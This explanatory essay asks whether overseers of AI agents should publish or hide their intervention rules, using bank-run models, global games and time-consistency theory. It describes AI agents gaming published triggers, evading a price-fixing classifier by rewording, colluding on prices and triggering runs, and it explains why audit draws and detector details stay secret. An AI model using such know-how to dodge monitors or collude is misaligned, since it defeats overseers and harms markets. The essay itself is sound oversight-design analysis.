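# Whether overseers of AI agents should publish their intervention rules or keep them secret

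## What an intervention rule is and why agents' beliefs about it matter

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal by acting on their own, and firms already use them to trade assets, set prices and move money. Their overseer may be a regulator, an exchange or the company that runs them. It needs an intervention rule, which is a plan for when to step in and what to do, and it has to decide how much of that rule to tell the agents. Bank regulators and tax inspectors have long faced the same choice with people, and it now comes up for financial AI. Danielsson (2024), in a paper with Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada, argues that AI makes financial crises faster and more severe, and proposes that the authorities respond by setting up automated crisis facilities. Anyone who knows what triggers such a facility can predict when it will act, so a central bank that builds one has to decide whether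 to publish the details or hide them from private firms' AI that might exploit them.

An intervention rule can help or do harm before anyone applies it, because agents act on what they expect the overseer to do. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) point out in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that an AI managing a bank's money will consider the central bank's likely response when choosing whether to stay in a shaky market or get out. If it concludes that the central bank is unprepared, getting out early may be its best move. Publishing the rule is one way to shape these expectations, but it is risky because an agent that can predict the overseer may stop just short of what would trigger an intervention.

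### Triggers, responses and who knows about them

An *overseer* is whoever watches AI agents and can halt, penalise, restrict or support them. An *intervention rule* is the overseer's plan for what to do when it observes a given condition. The condition is the *trigger*, and the action is the *response*. For example, if an exchange halts trading for fifteen minutes whenever an index falls by 7 per cent, the fall is the trigger and the halt is the response.

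Responses differ in whom they affect. A *backstop* protects those who do not join in the harm, for instance with a guarantee or an emergency loan. A *sanction* imposes a loss, such as a fine or a market ban, on those who do the harm. A trading halt is neither, since it stops everyone. One rule can include both a backstop and a sanction. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, note that a government can write deposit insurance so that depositors get their money back while the failed bank's owners, directors and officers still face punishment.

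The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research group at the London School of Economics, warns that penalties, reputational damage and bonus clawbacks mean nothing to an algorithm. That seems right about reputations and bonuses but too strong about penalties in general. An agent built to maximise trading profit will respond to anything that lowers its measured profit, including a fine if the firm deducts it from the agent's results. A fine charged only to the firm works less directly, because people there have to notice it, trace it to the agent and change what the agent does. This may be slow, since the Systemic Risk Centre says banks generally can't explain how their AI reaches its decisions.

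People often run together two choices that an overseer makes about a rule. It has to settle whether the response is *automatic*, meaning that it follows from the trigger without a fresh decision, or *discretionary*, meaning that someone decides at the time. Separately, it has to settle whether the agents get to know the rule beforehand. All four combinations exist:

- **Automatic and public.** A deposit insurance law binds the government to pay when a bank fails, and any depositor can read it.
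- **Discretionary and public.** A central bank tells banks that it can lend to them in an emergency and on what terms, and its officials still decide each time whether to lend.
- **Automatic and secret.** A payment company's software freezes an account the moment a fraud score crosses a line that the company does not disclose.
- **Discretionary and secret.** A market regulator's staff look through suspicious trades, keep their criteria to themselves and choose their cases one by one.

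People tend to confuse arguments about automating a response with arguments about publishing it. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that financial crises that used to take days or weeks will unfold in minutes or hours once AI manages the money, too fast for a committee to meet. That is a reason to automate the response, but not by itself a reason to publish it, since software can act just as fast on a secret threshold.

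Deposit insurance needs both properties. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, writes that an insurance law has the advantage of committing the government, whereas central bank lending leaves room for doubt. A government is committed when it is bound to a later action even if it would then prefer another. Diamond and Dybvig give the example of the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve could have lent to troubled banks but mostly did not. They note that when a lender has this choice, depositors may run simply because they doubt that it is willing to lend.

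But they also warn that a lender that always had to rescue banks would tempt them to take more risk, because someone else would bear part of the loss. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Banks might even take the same risk together, knowing that the rescue would cover them all. Keeping the rule secret would not necessarily prevent this, because banks that had watched a central bank rescue their rivals three times could guess the rule.

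### What an overseer can publish

An overseer can also publish some parts of a rule and withhold others. In an invented example, sellers on an online marketplace use AI agents to set prices, and the operator worries about price fixing. Its rule is to cap a product's price for a month if the average margin on that product stays 20 per cent above normal for three days. Each day it also picks 5 per cent of the agents at random, opens their message logs and runs a classifier (a program that scores text) to look for agreements on price. It removes any agent it catches from the site. The operator could publish or withhold any of the following.

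- **That the rule exists.** Sellers learn that the operator is watching for price fixing and may act, and nothing more.
- **The trigger.** This is the 20 per cent line and the three days.
- **The response.** Here it is the month-long cap, and expulsion for an agent whose messages give it away.
- **The odds of a check.** Each agent has a one in twenty chance on any given day.
- **The outcome of each random draw.** This means whose logs the operator will open today.
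- **The workings of the detector.** These include the classifier itself, the data behind it and the score at which a message counts as suspicious.

Knowing the odds of a check helps an agent that wants to cheat much less than knowing the day's draw, which determines whose logs are read. From the odds, the agent can work out whether it would gain from cheating on average, and a heavy enough penalty ensures that it wouldn't. But if it knows the draw, it can cheat safely on any day its own logs won't be read. An operator could therefore publish the odds with some confidence and still have good reason to keep the draw secret.

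The operator can likewise disclose the trigger without the detector. It can announce that it expels agents for agreeing on prices without revealing which phrases the classifier picks up. An agent that knew the phrases could go on fixing prices in other words. The 20 per cent line is harder to handle, because an agent that knows the line can hold margins at 19 per cent for ever. Both are cases of *gaming*, which means meeting the letter of a rule, or exploiting its response, while defeating its purpose. Danielsson and Uthemann give an example from bank regulation, in which a bank could use AI to find forms of borrowing that are economically the same as ordinary debt but count differently under the leverage limit.

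The case for publishing intervention rules comes from situations where agents do harm because they are unsure what others, including the overseer, are about to do. If knowing the rules only helped agents game them, an overseer would do best to publish very little.

### Ten depositors and a sound bank

The standard example is the bank run, and the standard model of bank runs is Diamond and Dybvig's. The model relies on the idea of an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. When a situation has several equilibria, what people do depends on what they expect others to do.

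A stripped-down version needs only ten depositors, each with 100 in the bank. The bank has lent the money out. Its assets will bring in 1,500 if it holds them to the end and 800 if it has to sell them all now. Anyone who withdraws today gets 100 for as long as the bank can raise the cash; if it can't pay all of them in full, those who withdraw split the 800. Those who wait share whatever the remaining assets bring in. What a depositor should do depends on the other nine:

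| Others who withdraw | A depositor who waits gets | A depositor who withdraws gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 |
| 3 | 134 | 100 |
| 5 | 112.50 | 100 |
| 6 | 94 | 100 |
| 7 | 62.50 | 100 |
| 8 | 0 | 89 |
| 9 | 0 | 80 |

If each depositor expects the others to stay, each stays, because staying pays 150 and withdrawing pays 100. If each expects the others to withdraw, each joins the queue, because staying pays nothing and withdrawing pays 80. Both outcomes are equilibria, since each depositor makes the best choice given what they expect. But in the second, the depositors get 700 less in total than in the first, even though the bank was sound. An equilibrium like the second, which is bad for the people the overseer protects, is a *harmful equilibrium*.

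The mechanism is easy to see in the numbers. To pay one depositor 100 today the bank must sell an eighth of its assets, and that eighth would have brought in 187.50 later. The people who wait bear the loss. So each withdrawal makes waiting less attractive to everybody else, and once six of the other nine are leaving, it is better to leave as well. Economists call this *strategic complementarity*: an action becomes more attractive to each agent as more of the others take it. (In the last row the gain from withdrawing slips a little, from 89 to 80, because the bank is already empty and one more person is sharing the 800.)

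The full model explains why anyone would set up such a fragile bank. Some depositors will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. Diamond works through a case in which 100 people deposit 1 each. The assets double if held to the end but return only the original amount if sold early. The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 people who need their money early withdraw, the bank sells 32 units, the other 68 grow to 136, and the 75 who waited get 1.813 each. People who dislike risk prefer this to holding the assets themselves, which would pay them 1 if they needed the money early and 2 if they did not. But if the patient depositors expect more than 56.25 per cent of all depositors to withdraw, they do better to withdraw too. The bank could rule out runs by paying no more than 1 to those who withdraw early, but then it would offer no advantage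 over holding the assets directly. An overseer that banned everything vulnerable to runs would also remove the benefit that such a bank provides.

The event that tips people from one equilibrium to the other need not have anything to do with the bank. Diamond and Dybvig mention a bad earnings report, a run at some other bank, and even sunspots. But nearly everybody must see the event and believe that others see it too. Diamond adds that a newspaper story could start a run even if many readers knew it was wrong, because they might still expect others to act on it. An overseer's public announcement also reaches everybody at once, so it can move many agents together, in either direction.

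### A promise that costs nothing

Now suppose that an overseer promises the ten depositors that anyone who waits will end up with at least 100. A depositor who expects the other nine to withdraw would get 100 by waiting and 80 by withdrawing, so she waits. Waiting now pays at least as well as withdrawing, whatever the others do. If six or seven others withdraw, the two choices pay the same, but a promise of 101 would break the tie. If the promise is credible, all ten wait and the assets bring in 150 for each of them, so, as Diamond and Dybvig write, "the promise will not need to be fulfilled".

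It matters a great deal that the depositors know about the decision. If the overseer had made the same decision and told no one, depositors who feared a run would all have withdrawn, nobody would have waited to collect, and the 700 would have been lost. The overseer pays nothing in either case, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from what the depositors believed.

The *credibility* of an announcement is the degree to which agents believe that the response will happen, and partial belief may not be enough to prevent a run. Suppose a depositor who expects everyone else to run thinks that the overseer will keep its word with probability *p*. Waiting is then worth 100 × *p* on average, against 80 for withdrawing, so the run stops being an equilibrium only if *p* is above 0.8. A cautious depositor would need a higher *p*. Depositors also have to believe that the overseer can pay. The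 most it could have to pay here is 200, when eight depositors withdraw and two wait, and an overseer that plainly could not raise 200 would persuade nobody. This is why Diamond and Dybvig think that governments are the natural providers of deposit insurance. A government can raise taxes after the event, while a private insurer has to hold reserves to make its promise believable.

A restriction can prevent a run just as a guarantee can. In Diamond's example, the bank could announce that it will pay out to 25 people and then close its counters until the assets mature. Patient depositors would know that their 1.813 was safe and have no reason to hurry, so the bank would not have to turn anyone away. Again, the difficulty is convincing them that the bank will do it. Another problem arises when the number of people with a real need varies from day to day. If 30 people need their money, a bank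 that stops at 25 shuts out five of them even though there is no run. Similarly, an overseer that halts AI agents at a fixed level of activity would stop harmless work on a busy day.

The guarantee also costs nothing only because the bank is sound. If the assets were going to bring in 700 rather than 1,500, the overseer would owe the ten depositors 300 even if none of them panicked. The model treats the assets as fixed, but a real bank chooses them and might choose worse ones once it had a guarantee. Diamond and Dybvig make this point and expect deposit insurance to need bank regulation alongside it.

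### Harm that nobody ordered

AI agents can arrive at outcomes like these without being told to do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but fail to act together. The researchers trained one driving model on American conventions for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian ones, and the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without that training. Conflict, as they broadly define it, occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome even though another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. A bank run is an example, since each depositor wants to withdraw first. They suggest that AI assistants that switch people's savings between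 accounts could start one, and in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026), language models caused runs on viable banks though nobody had told them to destabilise anything. Collusion is cooperation that harms others. Sellers can collude without communicating if each one's pricing software learns that its rival will match any price cut, and so keeps the price high. Hammond and colleagues cite the German petrol market, where margins rose by 28 per cent in places with two competing stations after stations adopted pricing algorithms. A guarantee that calms depositors would not help here, because the sellers benefit from the high price. An overseer would have to make the high price unprofitable.

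## How a known response can stop agents coordinating on harm

An overseer can sometimes make a harmful plan unprofitable just by announcing how it will respond. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) make this argument for central banks in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*. They propose automated crisis facilities that would lend or buy assets on terms set in advance. If the central bank credibly announces that it will step in once prices have fallen by a certain amount, trading AI has no reason to join a strategy that makes money only if prices fall further. They compare this with how central banks steer short-term interest rates. Traders know that the bank can and will enforce the rate it announces, so the market settles at that rate and the bank may not have to act.

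In an invented example, an asset trades at 100. A group of trading agents could borrow it, sell it, drive the price down to 80 and buy it back, earning 20 per unit before costs of 12. The central bank announces that it will buy any amount at 90. The agents can now earn at most 10, which doesn't cover their costs, so they never start and the bank never buys anything. With a floor of 85, they could still earn 15, a profit of 3 after costs, without the price ever going below the floor.

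### Four premises

The argument works only if four things are true, and most objections to publishing a rule attack one of them.

1. **Agents know the rule.** An agent that has never heard of the floor at 90 will go ahead and sell. An overseer that keeps its rule secret gives up this premise on purpose. It can also fail for a published rule, if agents don't take the rule into account when they decide.
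2. **The harmful plan pays only beyond the trigger.** The floor at 85 breaks this premise. So do agents that stop just short of a published line, or that hurry to finish before anyone crosses it. The case for hiding a detector, a random draw or the model behind a test is also an attack on this premise.
3. **Agents believe that the response will come.** When the moment arrives, the overseer may prefer not to pay, fine or halt anyone, and agents may see this coming.
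4. **The response does not itself reward them.** An agent that owns a lot of the asset may be glad to sell it to the central bank at 90. It might take more risk because of the floor, or even help to push the price down to it.

Danielsson and Uthemann concede that a badly designed facility invites gaming and moral hazard, and they warn that AI may learn to anticipate interventions that follow a rule. They argue, however, that a facility that rules out the bad equilibrium gives little encouragement to take risks, because nobody ever draws on it. This argument depends on the other premises. If agents doubt the facility or find a way round it, they will bring about the stress it was supposed to prevent, and the central bank will have to pay.

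The example of the ten depositors doesn't show how much a known response achieves when agents only half believe in it, or when it covers only part of their losses. Staying and running were both equilibria, and nothing in the example determined which would happen.

### How a little uncertainty settles the outcome

Economists often get round this problem with a *global game*, a coordination game in which each agent sees a slightly different noisy signal of the true situation. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the idea in 1993. Morris and Shin explain it with Carlsson and van Damme's example of two investors in their survey *Global Games* (2000), which came out as a book chapter in 2003.

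Each of two investors can put money into a project, whose quality is measured by a number θ (theta), or stay out and get 0. An investor who invests gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if the other stays out. Suppose first that both know θ exactly. If θ is above 1, each invests whatever the other does, and if it is below 0, neither invests. If θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which both stay out.

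Now suppose that each investor sees θ with a small error of their own. Someone whose estimate is below 0 still stays out. If an investor's estimate is 0 or slightly above, the other investor's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher. There is about an even chance that the other one sees a number below 0 and stays out, so investing would lose about a half on average, and this investor stays out too. Anyone with a slightly higher estimate has to allow for that, and so on upwards. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, Morris and Shin's equation implies that after one step of this reasoning nobody with an estimate below 0.15 invests. The next three steps raise the cutoff to 0.25, 0.31 and 0.36, and it never gets past 0.5. The same reasoning works downwards from 1, above which everyone invests, and also stops at 0.5. The only equilibrium left is for each investor to invest if their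 estimate is above 0.5. This is true however small the errors are, as long as they aren't zero.

The result extends to any number of agents. An agent whose estimate lies exactly on the dividing line can't tell where it ranks, so it considers the share of others with a higher estimate equally likely to be anything from none to all. Morris and Shin show that the outcome is the same as if every agent assumed that each possible share was equally likely and chose its best action. The prediction therefore doesn't require agents to work through the whole chain of reasoning.

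The single outcome can still be bad. If θ is 0.3, both investors would gain by investing together, but both stay out because neither can count on the other. Runs still happen in a global game, but the method makes it possible to work out when they happen, and therefore how much rarer a given response would make them.

Morris and Shin applied the method to currency crises in 1998. In their model, speculators decide whether to sell a currency, and the central bank gives up its fixed exchange rate if too many of them sell. In the later survey, they ask what happens if the bank arranges a line of credit with foreign banks beforehand, as Argentina had done. When the speculators' errors are very small, a little more credit makes a collapse less likely only because speculators who know about it are less willing to sell. The money itself does not defeat an attack in any case that matters. So in this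 model, a small secret credit line would achieve almost nothing, although the bank would pay just as much to arrange it.

### The run threshold

The July 2025 version of Danielsson and Uthemann's paper contains a simple global game of the same kind. An agent can stay in a market or run. Running pays 0. Staying costs *c* and returns *b* if there is no crisis, or nothing if there is one. The strength of the system, θ, is the share of agents that have to run before it fails. If θ is 0.3, for instance, a crisis happens if more than 30 per cent of the agents run.

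If every share of runners is equally likely, the chance that the share is below the system's underlying strength, θ, is θ. Staying is then worth *b* × θ − *c* on average, which beats running when θ is above *c*/*b*. This ratio is the *run threshold*, the strength below which agents run and the system fails. With a cost *c* of 4 and a return *b* of 10, the threshold is 0.4. A system with a strength of 0.35 collapses, even though it would have survived if two thirds of the agents had stayed.

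This model doesn't include a central bank, and Danielsson and Uthemann argue for automatic facilities in words rather than deriving the case from their equations. They write that a facility can "raise the cut-off", but in the model agents run whenever strength is below the cut-off, so a higher cut-off would mean more runs. For their argument to hold, the facility must lower it.

It is easy to add such a facility, although the calculation that follows is not in their paper. Suppose the overseer promises a backstop that pays *s* to each agent that stays, if there is a crisis. Staying is now worth *b* − *c* with probability θ and *s* − *c* otherwise. It beats running when θ is above

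(*c* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*).

With *c* = 4 and *b* = 10, a payment of 2 lowers the run threshold from 0.4 to 0.25, and a payment of 4 lowers it to 0 because it covers the whole cost of staying.

Under the formula, a payment also lowers the threshold less when agents doubt it will arrive. If agents do not mind risk, they value a payment of 4 that they think has a 50 per cent chance of arriving the same as a certain payment of 2. The threshold then falls only to 0.25, whereas a certain payment of 4 would lower it to 0.

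| Chance that agents give to a payment of 4 | Expected payment | Run threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 4 | 0 |

This gives one way to measure how much protection an overseer loses through secrecy. Suppose an overseer has firmly decided to pay 4 but keeps this secret, and the agents think there is an even chance that it will pay. It gets no more protection than it would from publicly promising to pay 2, and it will see runs at strengths between 0 and 0.25 that an announcement could have prevented. Even small doubts reduce protection surprisingly much, because moving agents from 75 per cent belief to certainty lowers the threshold by about twice as much as moving them from 0 to 25 per cent. An overseer that wants the full effect therefore has to be nearly certain of being believed, which is hardly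 possible if its rule is secret.

In the same table, however, secrecy is better for an overseer that does not intend to pay. If it says nothing and agents still assume a one-in-two chance of payment, the threshold is 0.25, while an honest announcement would raise it back to 0.4. The value of publishing therefore depends on what agents would have believed otherwise.

A promise did not help the ten depositors until they thought it had more than an 80 per cent chance of being kept, because only then did running stop being an equilibrium. In the global game, any increase in their confidence in the promise helps. This matters for policy because a real overseer can seldom offer full and certain protection, and under the older model anything less would seem useless.

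The same arithmetic applies to a sanction. If each agent that runs in a crisis expects to pay a fine of 2, the threshold is again 0.25, because it depends only on how staying compares with running. A fine differs in that it costs the overseer nothing to promise, but it also falls on agents whose owners really needed the money.

Payments to agents that leave have the opposite effect. If the overseer gave 1 to everyone who left, the threshold in the example would rise from 0.4 to 0.5. Morris and Shin find the same effect in lending, when many lenders must decide whether to renew a loan to the same borrower and those who refuse get some collateral. For one set of numbers they plot, a loan that should repay 1 is worth 0.50 with no collateral and only about 0.24 with collateral of 0.1. The collateral gives each lender something to fall back on, so they all leave sooner and the borrower fails more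 often. An overseer that tries to calm a market by making it easy for agents to get out could do damage in the same way.

### Faster agents

Danielsson and Uthemann also use the model to show why AI would make runs more common. They let a share *m* of the agents be AI, which always gets out in time if it tries, while a human's attempt succeeds only with probability *p*. The run threshold becomes

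(*c*/*b*) × [(1 − *m*) × *p* + *m*].

The part in square brackets is the share of attempts that succeed. If only half of human attempts succeed, the threshold in the example is 0.2 with no AI agents, 0.3 when half of the agents are AI, and 0.4 when all of them are. Slow humans protect the system because an attempt to leave that comes too late does it no harm. Every agent knows this, so each has less reason to fear the others.

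A backstop can offset the effect. If we add one to this version of the model, which again goes beyond the paper, an overseer of a fully automated market would have to promise 2.5 to those who stay just to get back to the human threshold of 0.2. The overseer could also slow the agents down. Letting only half of the AI's attempts through would bring the threshold back to 0.2 without any payment. However, all the agents in this model move at once, so we can't tell from it whether they would rush to leave before such a limit took effect.

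### Announcements that also describe the situation

Besides the four premises about the response, the argument requires that the announcement reveal nothing new about the situation itself, such as how weak the system is. There is only one equilibrium because agents have slightly different readings of θ. If the announcement gives them all the same precise reading, and each knows that the others have it too, staying and running can both be equilibria again, as they were for the ten depositors.

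Morris and Shin work out how precise a public signal has to be for this to happen. In their investment example, let the error in the public signal have a standard deviation of τ (tau), and the error in each agent's private signal one of σ (sigma). There is only one equilibrium, whatever the public signal turns out to be, if

(σ² / τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

Private signals have to be about three times as precise as the public one if the public error is 0.1, and about 28 times as precise if it is 0.01. So the more precise the overseer's announcements are, the more precise the agents' own information has to be relative to them. In *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, Hellwig (2002) reaches a matching result for signals that keep improving. The several equilibria return if the variance of the public signal shrinks at more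 than half the rate of the private one. For example, if the private variance falls by a factor of 100, the public variance only has to fall by somewhat more than a factor of 10.

Even when there is only one equilibrium, a public signal can move agents far more than its content justifies. If the public signal has an error of 0.1 and the private signal an error of 0.03, which meets the condition for a single equilibrium, an agent that combines the two sensibly gives the public signal a weight of only 8 per cent. When the public signal is 0.5, agents invest if their combined estimate is above 0.5. When it is 0.4, which is only slightly worse news, they invest only if their estimate is above about 0.82. Each agent has barely changed its own view of the project, but it knows that all the others have seen the same bad news and will be more cautious, and that they know this about each other. Morris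 and Shin think this explains why markets seem to overreact when a central banker says something everyone already knew. They also note that briefing hundreds of traders at once moves a market more than giving each of them the same briefing alone.

An overseer can publish a rule without publishing live readings of the system, and these results suggest treating the two differently. Agents can learn from the rule what they will get in a crisis, whereas live readings let everyone see at the same moment how close the crisis is. If an overseer announced a backstop but also published a minute-by-minute index of market weakness, the index might undo some of the backstop's benefit.

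How much this matters depends on the size of the backstop. In the example with a cost of 4, a promise of slightly more than 4 makes staying the better choice whatever the others do, so no public signal can cause a run. A promise of 2 lowers the threshold to 0.25 only while agents are unsure of exactly what the others see. If they all knew the system's strength precisely, running would again be an equilibrium at every strength between 0 and 1.

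An intervention can also give agents information. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) studies a policymaker who can raise the cost of attacking, as a central bank does when it raises interest rates to defend its currency. Each agent who attacks pays *r* and receives 1 if the attack succeeds. If the policymaker fixes *r* in advance, there is a single equilibrium, in which the defence fails when its strength is below 1 − *r*. Raising *r* from 0.3 to 0.5 therefore lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5.

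The result changes if the policymaker chooses *r* after seeing the situation. Raising *r* has drawbacks for the policymaker. A very weak policymaker won't raise it because holding on is worth too little to justify them, and a very strong one doesn't need to. When agents see *r* go up, they can infer that the policymaker is neither, and so that an attack might work if enough of them joined it. They can react in different ways. If they ignore *r*, the policymaker gains nothing by raising it and never does. If they back off only when *r* reaches a particular level, the policymaker has to raise it to exactly that level, and the agents could settle on any of many levels. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap, because the agents' expectations determine which policy will work. They ask, for example, whether emergency lending by a central bank would end a crisis or convince everyone that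 the banks are in trouble. The trap exists even if each agent sees the policy with its own error.

This favours rules that the overseer adopts in quiet times, because agents can't infer anything about today's situation from the decision to adopt them. But the single-equilibrium result applies to a policy that stays the same in all circumstances, such as a standing guarantee. Many intervention rules have a trigger, and agents can infer from the response that it has been met. They already know this if the trigger is a market price, but they learn something new if it is a figure that only the overseer can see, such as the total borrowing of all banks. An automatic rule based on such a figure could set off some of the same guessing as a decision made on the spot, though agents could rule out that the overseer had acted for some other reason.

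### What students did in the laboratory

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) tests whether people behave as these models predict. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes the experiment in detail. There were 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with 15 students. Two sessions used students who had already played, so 345 took part in all. The instructions did not mention speculation or attacks. Students chose between option A, which paid 20 or 50 points for certain, and option B, which paid *Y* points if enough others chose it and nothing otherwise.

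The computer drew *Y* at random between 10 and 90. A higher *Y* stood for a weaker economy, so option B, the attack, paid more and needed fewer people to succeed. In most sessions, it needed 10 of the 15 students when *Y* was 40 and 5 when *Y* was 60. Everyone saw *Y* in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each student saw a private number within 10 points of it. Each session had 16 rounds of ten decisions, and after every round students learned how many had chosen B.

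Most students soon settled on a threshold and attacked when the number they saw was above it. Among those new to the game, 92 per cent of strategies fitted this pattern and avoided obviously bad choices. The table shows the value of *Y* above which attacks succeeded, on average, so a higher value means fewer successful attacks.

| Certain payment | Students needed for an attack | Theory, private signals | Observed, private signals | Observed, public signal |
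|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | fewer | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | more | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | fewer | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50 | more | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

Students earned a guaranteed payment for not attacking. Raising it from 20 to 50 made attacks rarer in every case, as the theory predicts, but the effect was weaker than predicted. When signals were private and an attack needed the higher number of attackers to succeed, the dividing line moved up by about 11 points, against a prediction of 24. With the lower number, it moved by 23 points, against 29. An overseer that used a global game to choose the size of its backstop might therefore choose one that was too small.

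Outcomes were fairly predictable with a public signal, even though the game had several equilibria. A single threshold separated the values at which attacks failed from those at which they succeeded in 24 of the 26 sets of rounds with a public signal, but in only 9 of the 24 with private signals. The range of values in which an attack might go either way was 2.55 points wide with a public signal and 3.68 with private ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The public signal also made successful attacks slightly more common. It lowered the threshold by 2.45 points, which made a successful attack about 3 percentage points more likely. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that students who all saw the same number faced less uncertainty, and so were willing to attack when success required more of them to join in. Information that helps agents coordinate helps them do whatever earns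 them the most, which in this game was attacking.

Every student in the experiment knew the payoffs and how many attackers were needed for an attack to succeed. The sessions differed only in the information students had about *Y*. The results can therefore help decide whether to publish live readings of a system, but they don't show what happens when an overseer hides the rule itself.

Later experiments support the theory less well. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, describe the laboratory support for its predictions as limited, and point to work in which models of people who reason only a few steps ahead often fit the behaviour better. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, tested games in which the players differ from one another, so the full theory and the short cut give different answers.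 Players' choices were closer to the short cut, in which each player treats every possible share of the others joining in as equally likely. The run threshold of *c*/*b* rests on that assumption, so it may describe real behaviour better than the elaborate reasoning economists first used to justify it.

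## Why an overseer may not do what it announced, and whether vagueness helps

An overseer that announces a response faces the downsides only if it later has to act. By then the announcement has failed to prevent the harm, and acting may be worse for the overseer than doing nothing. A plan has *time consistency* if the planner still wants to carry it out when the time comes. Many intervention rules lack it, including some that the overseer adopted in good faith, and agents that can work this out have no reason to believe the overseer will follow those rules.

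### A halt that costs more than the violation

A hypothetical company runs a fleet of AI purchasing agents. On any day, the agents can spend more than their clients allowed. Halting the fleet for the day stops the overspending but loses the company 10 in work, while letting the violation pass loses it 6. The company announces that it will halt the fleet after every violation.

Then the agents overspend. The company would lose 10 by intervening and 6 by letting the violation pass, so it lets it pass. The agents could foresee this just by knowing the two costs, so the announcement doesn't deter them, and the company loses 6 a day.

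Suppose the company instead installs software that halts the fleet as soon as a monitor reports a violation, and nobody can override it. If the agents lose more from a halt than they gain from overspending, they stop overspending. The company's only losses then come from false alarms. If the monitor raises a false alarm on a share *f* of days, the average loss is 10 × *f* a day, which is below 6 if *f* is below 60 per cent.

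The software deters the agents only if they know about it. If the company installs it secretly, they will still expect to get away with overspending, and each violation will cost the company 10 instead of 6 until they learn otherwise. A secret automatic sanction can therefore be worse than no sanction.

The limit of 60 per cent is too high for most real monitors, because it assumes that the agents would otherwise overspend every day. If they would overspend on one day in twenty, the average loss from violations is only 0.3 a day, and the halt is worthwhile only if false alarms occur on fewer than 3 per cent of days.

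False alarms also weaken the deterrent. An agent that expects a halt anyway has less to lose by misbehaving. If it gains *g* from a violation and loses *h* in a halt, and the monitor catches a share *d* of violations, it behaves only if

*g* < (*d* − *f*) × *h*.

With a gain of 3 and a loss of 5, false alarms must occur on fewer than 40 per cent of days even if the monitor catches every violation, and on fewer than 20 per cent if it catches 80 per cent of them.

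Another assumption is that nobody can switch the software off. Overriding the halt would save the company 4 at the moment of a violation, so agents will believe in the halt only if an override would cost the company more than 4. A contract with the clients might impose a penalty that large, or an outside body might control the override. If the company keeps an emergency switch for itself, it can still cancel the halt, so automation alone does not commit it to halting.

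The company could also announce a milder response, such as a half-day halt. If that stopped the overspending and cost the company 5, the company would want to impose it even without any software, since 5 is less than 6. But the agents would lose only 2.5, half as much as before, which would deter an agent that gains 2 from overspending but not one that gains 3.

### The best plan and the best choice on the day

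Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the problem is general. They call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given both what people have already done and that the policymaker will choose the same way later. They proved that a consistent policy is usually not the best policy overall.

Two periods are enough for the proof. In the first, people make decisions that depend partly on the policy they expect in the second. A policymaker who plans ahead should choose the later policy so that

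A + B × C = 0.

A is the effect on welfare of a small change in the later policy if people's earlier decisions stay the same. B is how much the change would alter those decisions if people expected it, and C is how much the altered decisions would affect welfare. By the second period, the earlier decisions have already been made, so a policymaker choosing then sets A to zero and ignores B and C. This choice matches the one made in advance only if B or C is zero, meaning that people don't look ahead or that changing their decisions wouldn't affect welfare. In the fleet example, B × C corresponds to the deterrent value of the halt, which the company stops counting once the agents have overspent.

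One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built houses. If people were sure that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they know it will protect them once enough houses stand there, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. A promise to withhold help can therefore be as hard to believe as a threat to punish. Patents raise the same issue. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it freely, yet few people would seriously propose deciding on patent protection this way, because inventors would expect to lose their protection.

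The policymaker need not be short-sighted or selfish for this to happen. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker considers the whole future and wants what the public wants. In *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, Stokey (2003) says the surprising part is that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where no one's goals conflict.

As a remedy, Kydland and Prescott recommend rules simple enough for everyone to notice when the policymaker departs from them, and institutions that make the rules slow to change. For instance, Congress could pass tax and money supply rules that take effect only after two years. An overseer of AI agents could similarly commit to a notice period for any change to its rule. However, Kydland and Prescott would allow quicker changes in an emergency, and when agents break a rule, the situation will often look like an emergency, so someone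 other than the overseer would probably have to decide whether the exception applied.

AI developers face the same temptation when they publish if-then safety policies, in which a company promises to hold back a model or add safeguards if the model turns out to have some dangerous ability. The company writes the rule, runs the test and loses out if the model is delayed. It may also foresee that a model will have the ability, and if it relaxes the rule before then, it never literally breaks its promise. Requiring notice of rule changes helps only if the notice period is longer than the company can see ahead. If the company can tell six months ahead that a model will have the ability, a three-month notice period still leaves it time to change the rule.

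A developer can also have a good reason to revise its policy, such as learning that a test measures the wrong thing. Outsiders will struggle to distinguish such a revision from one made to avoid the losses of following the policy. It would help if the original policy stated what evidence would justify relaxing it, because the developer would have set that standard before knowing which standard would suit it.

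### Whether a reputation can replace a binding rule

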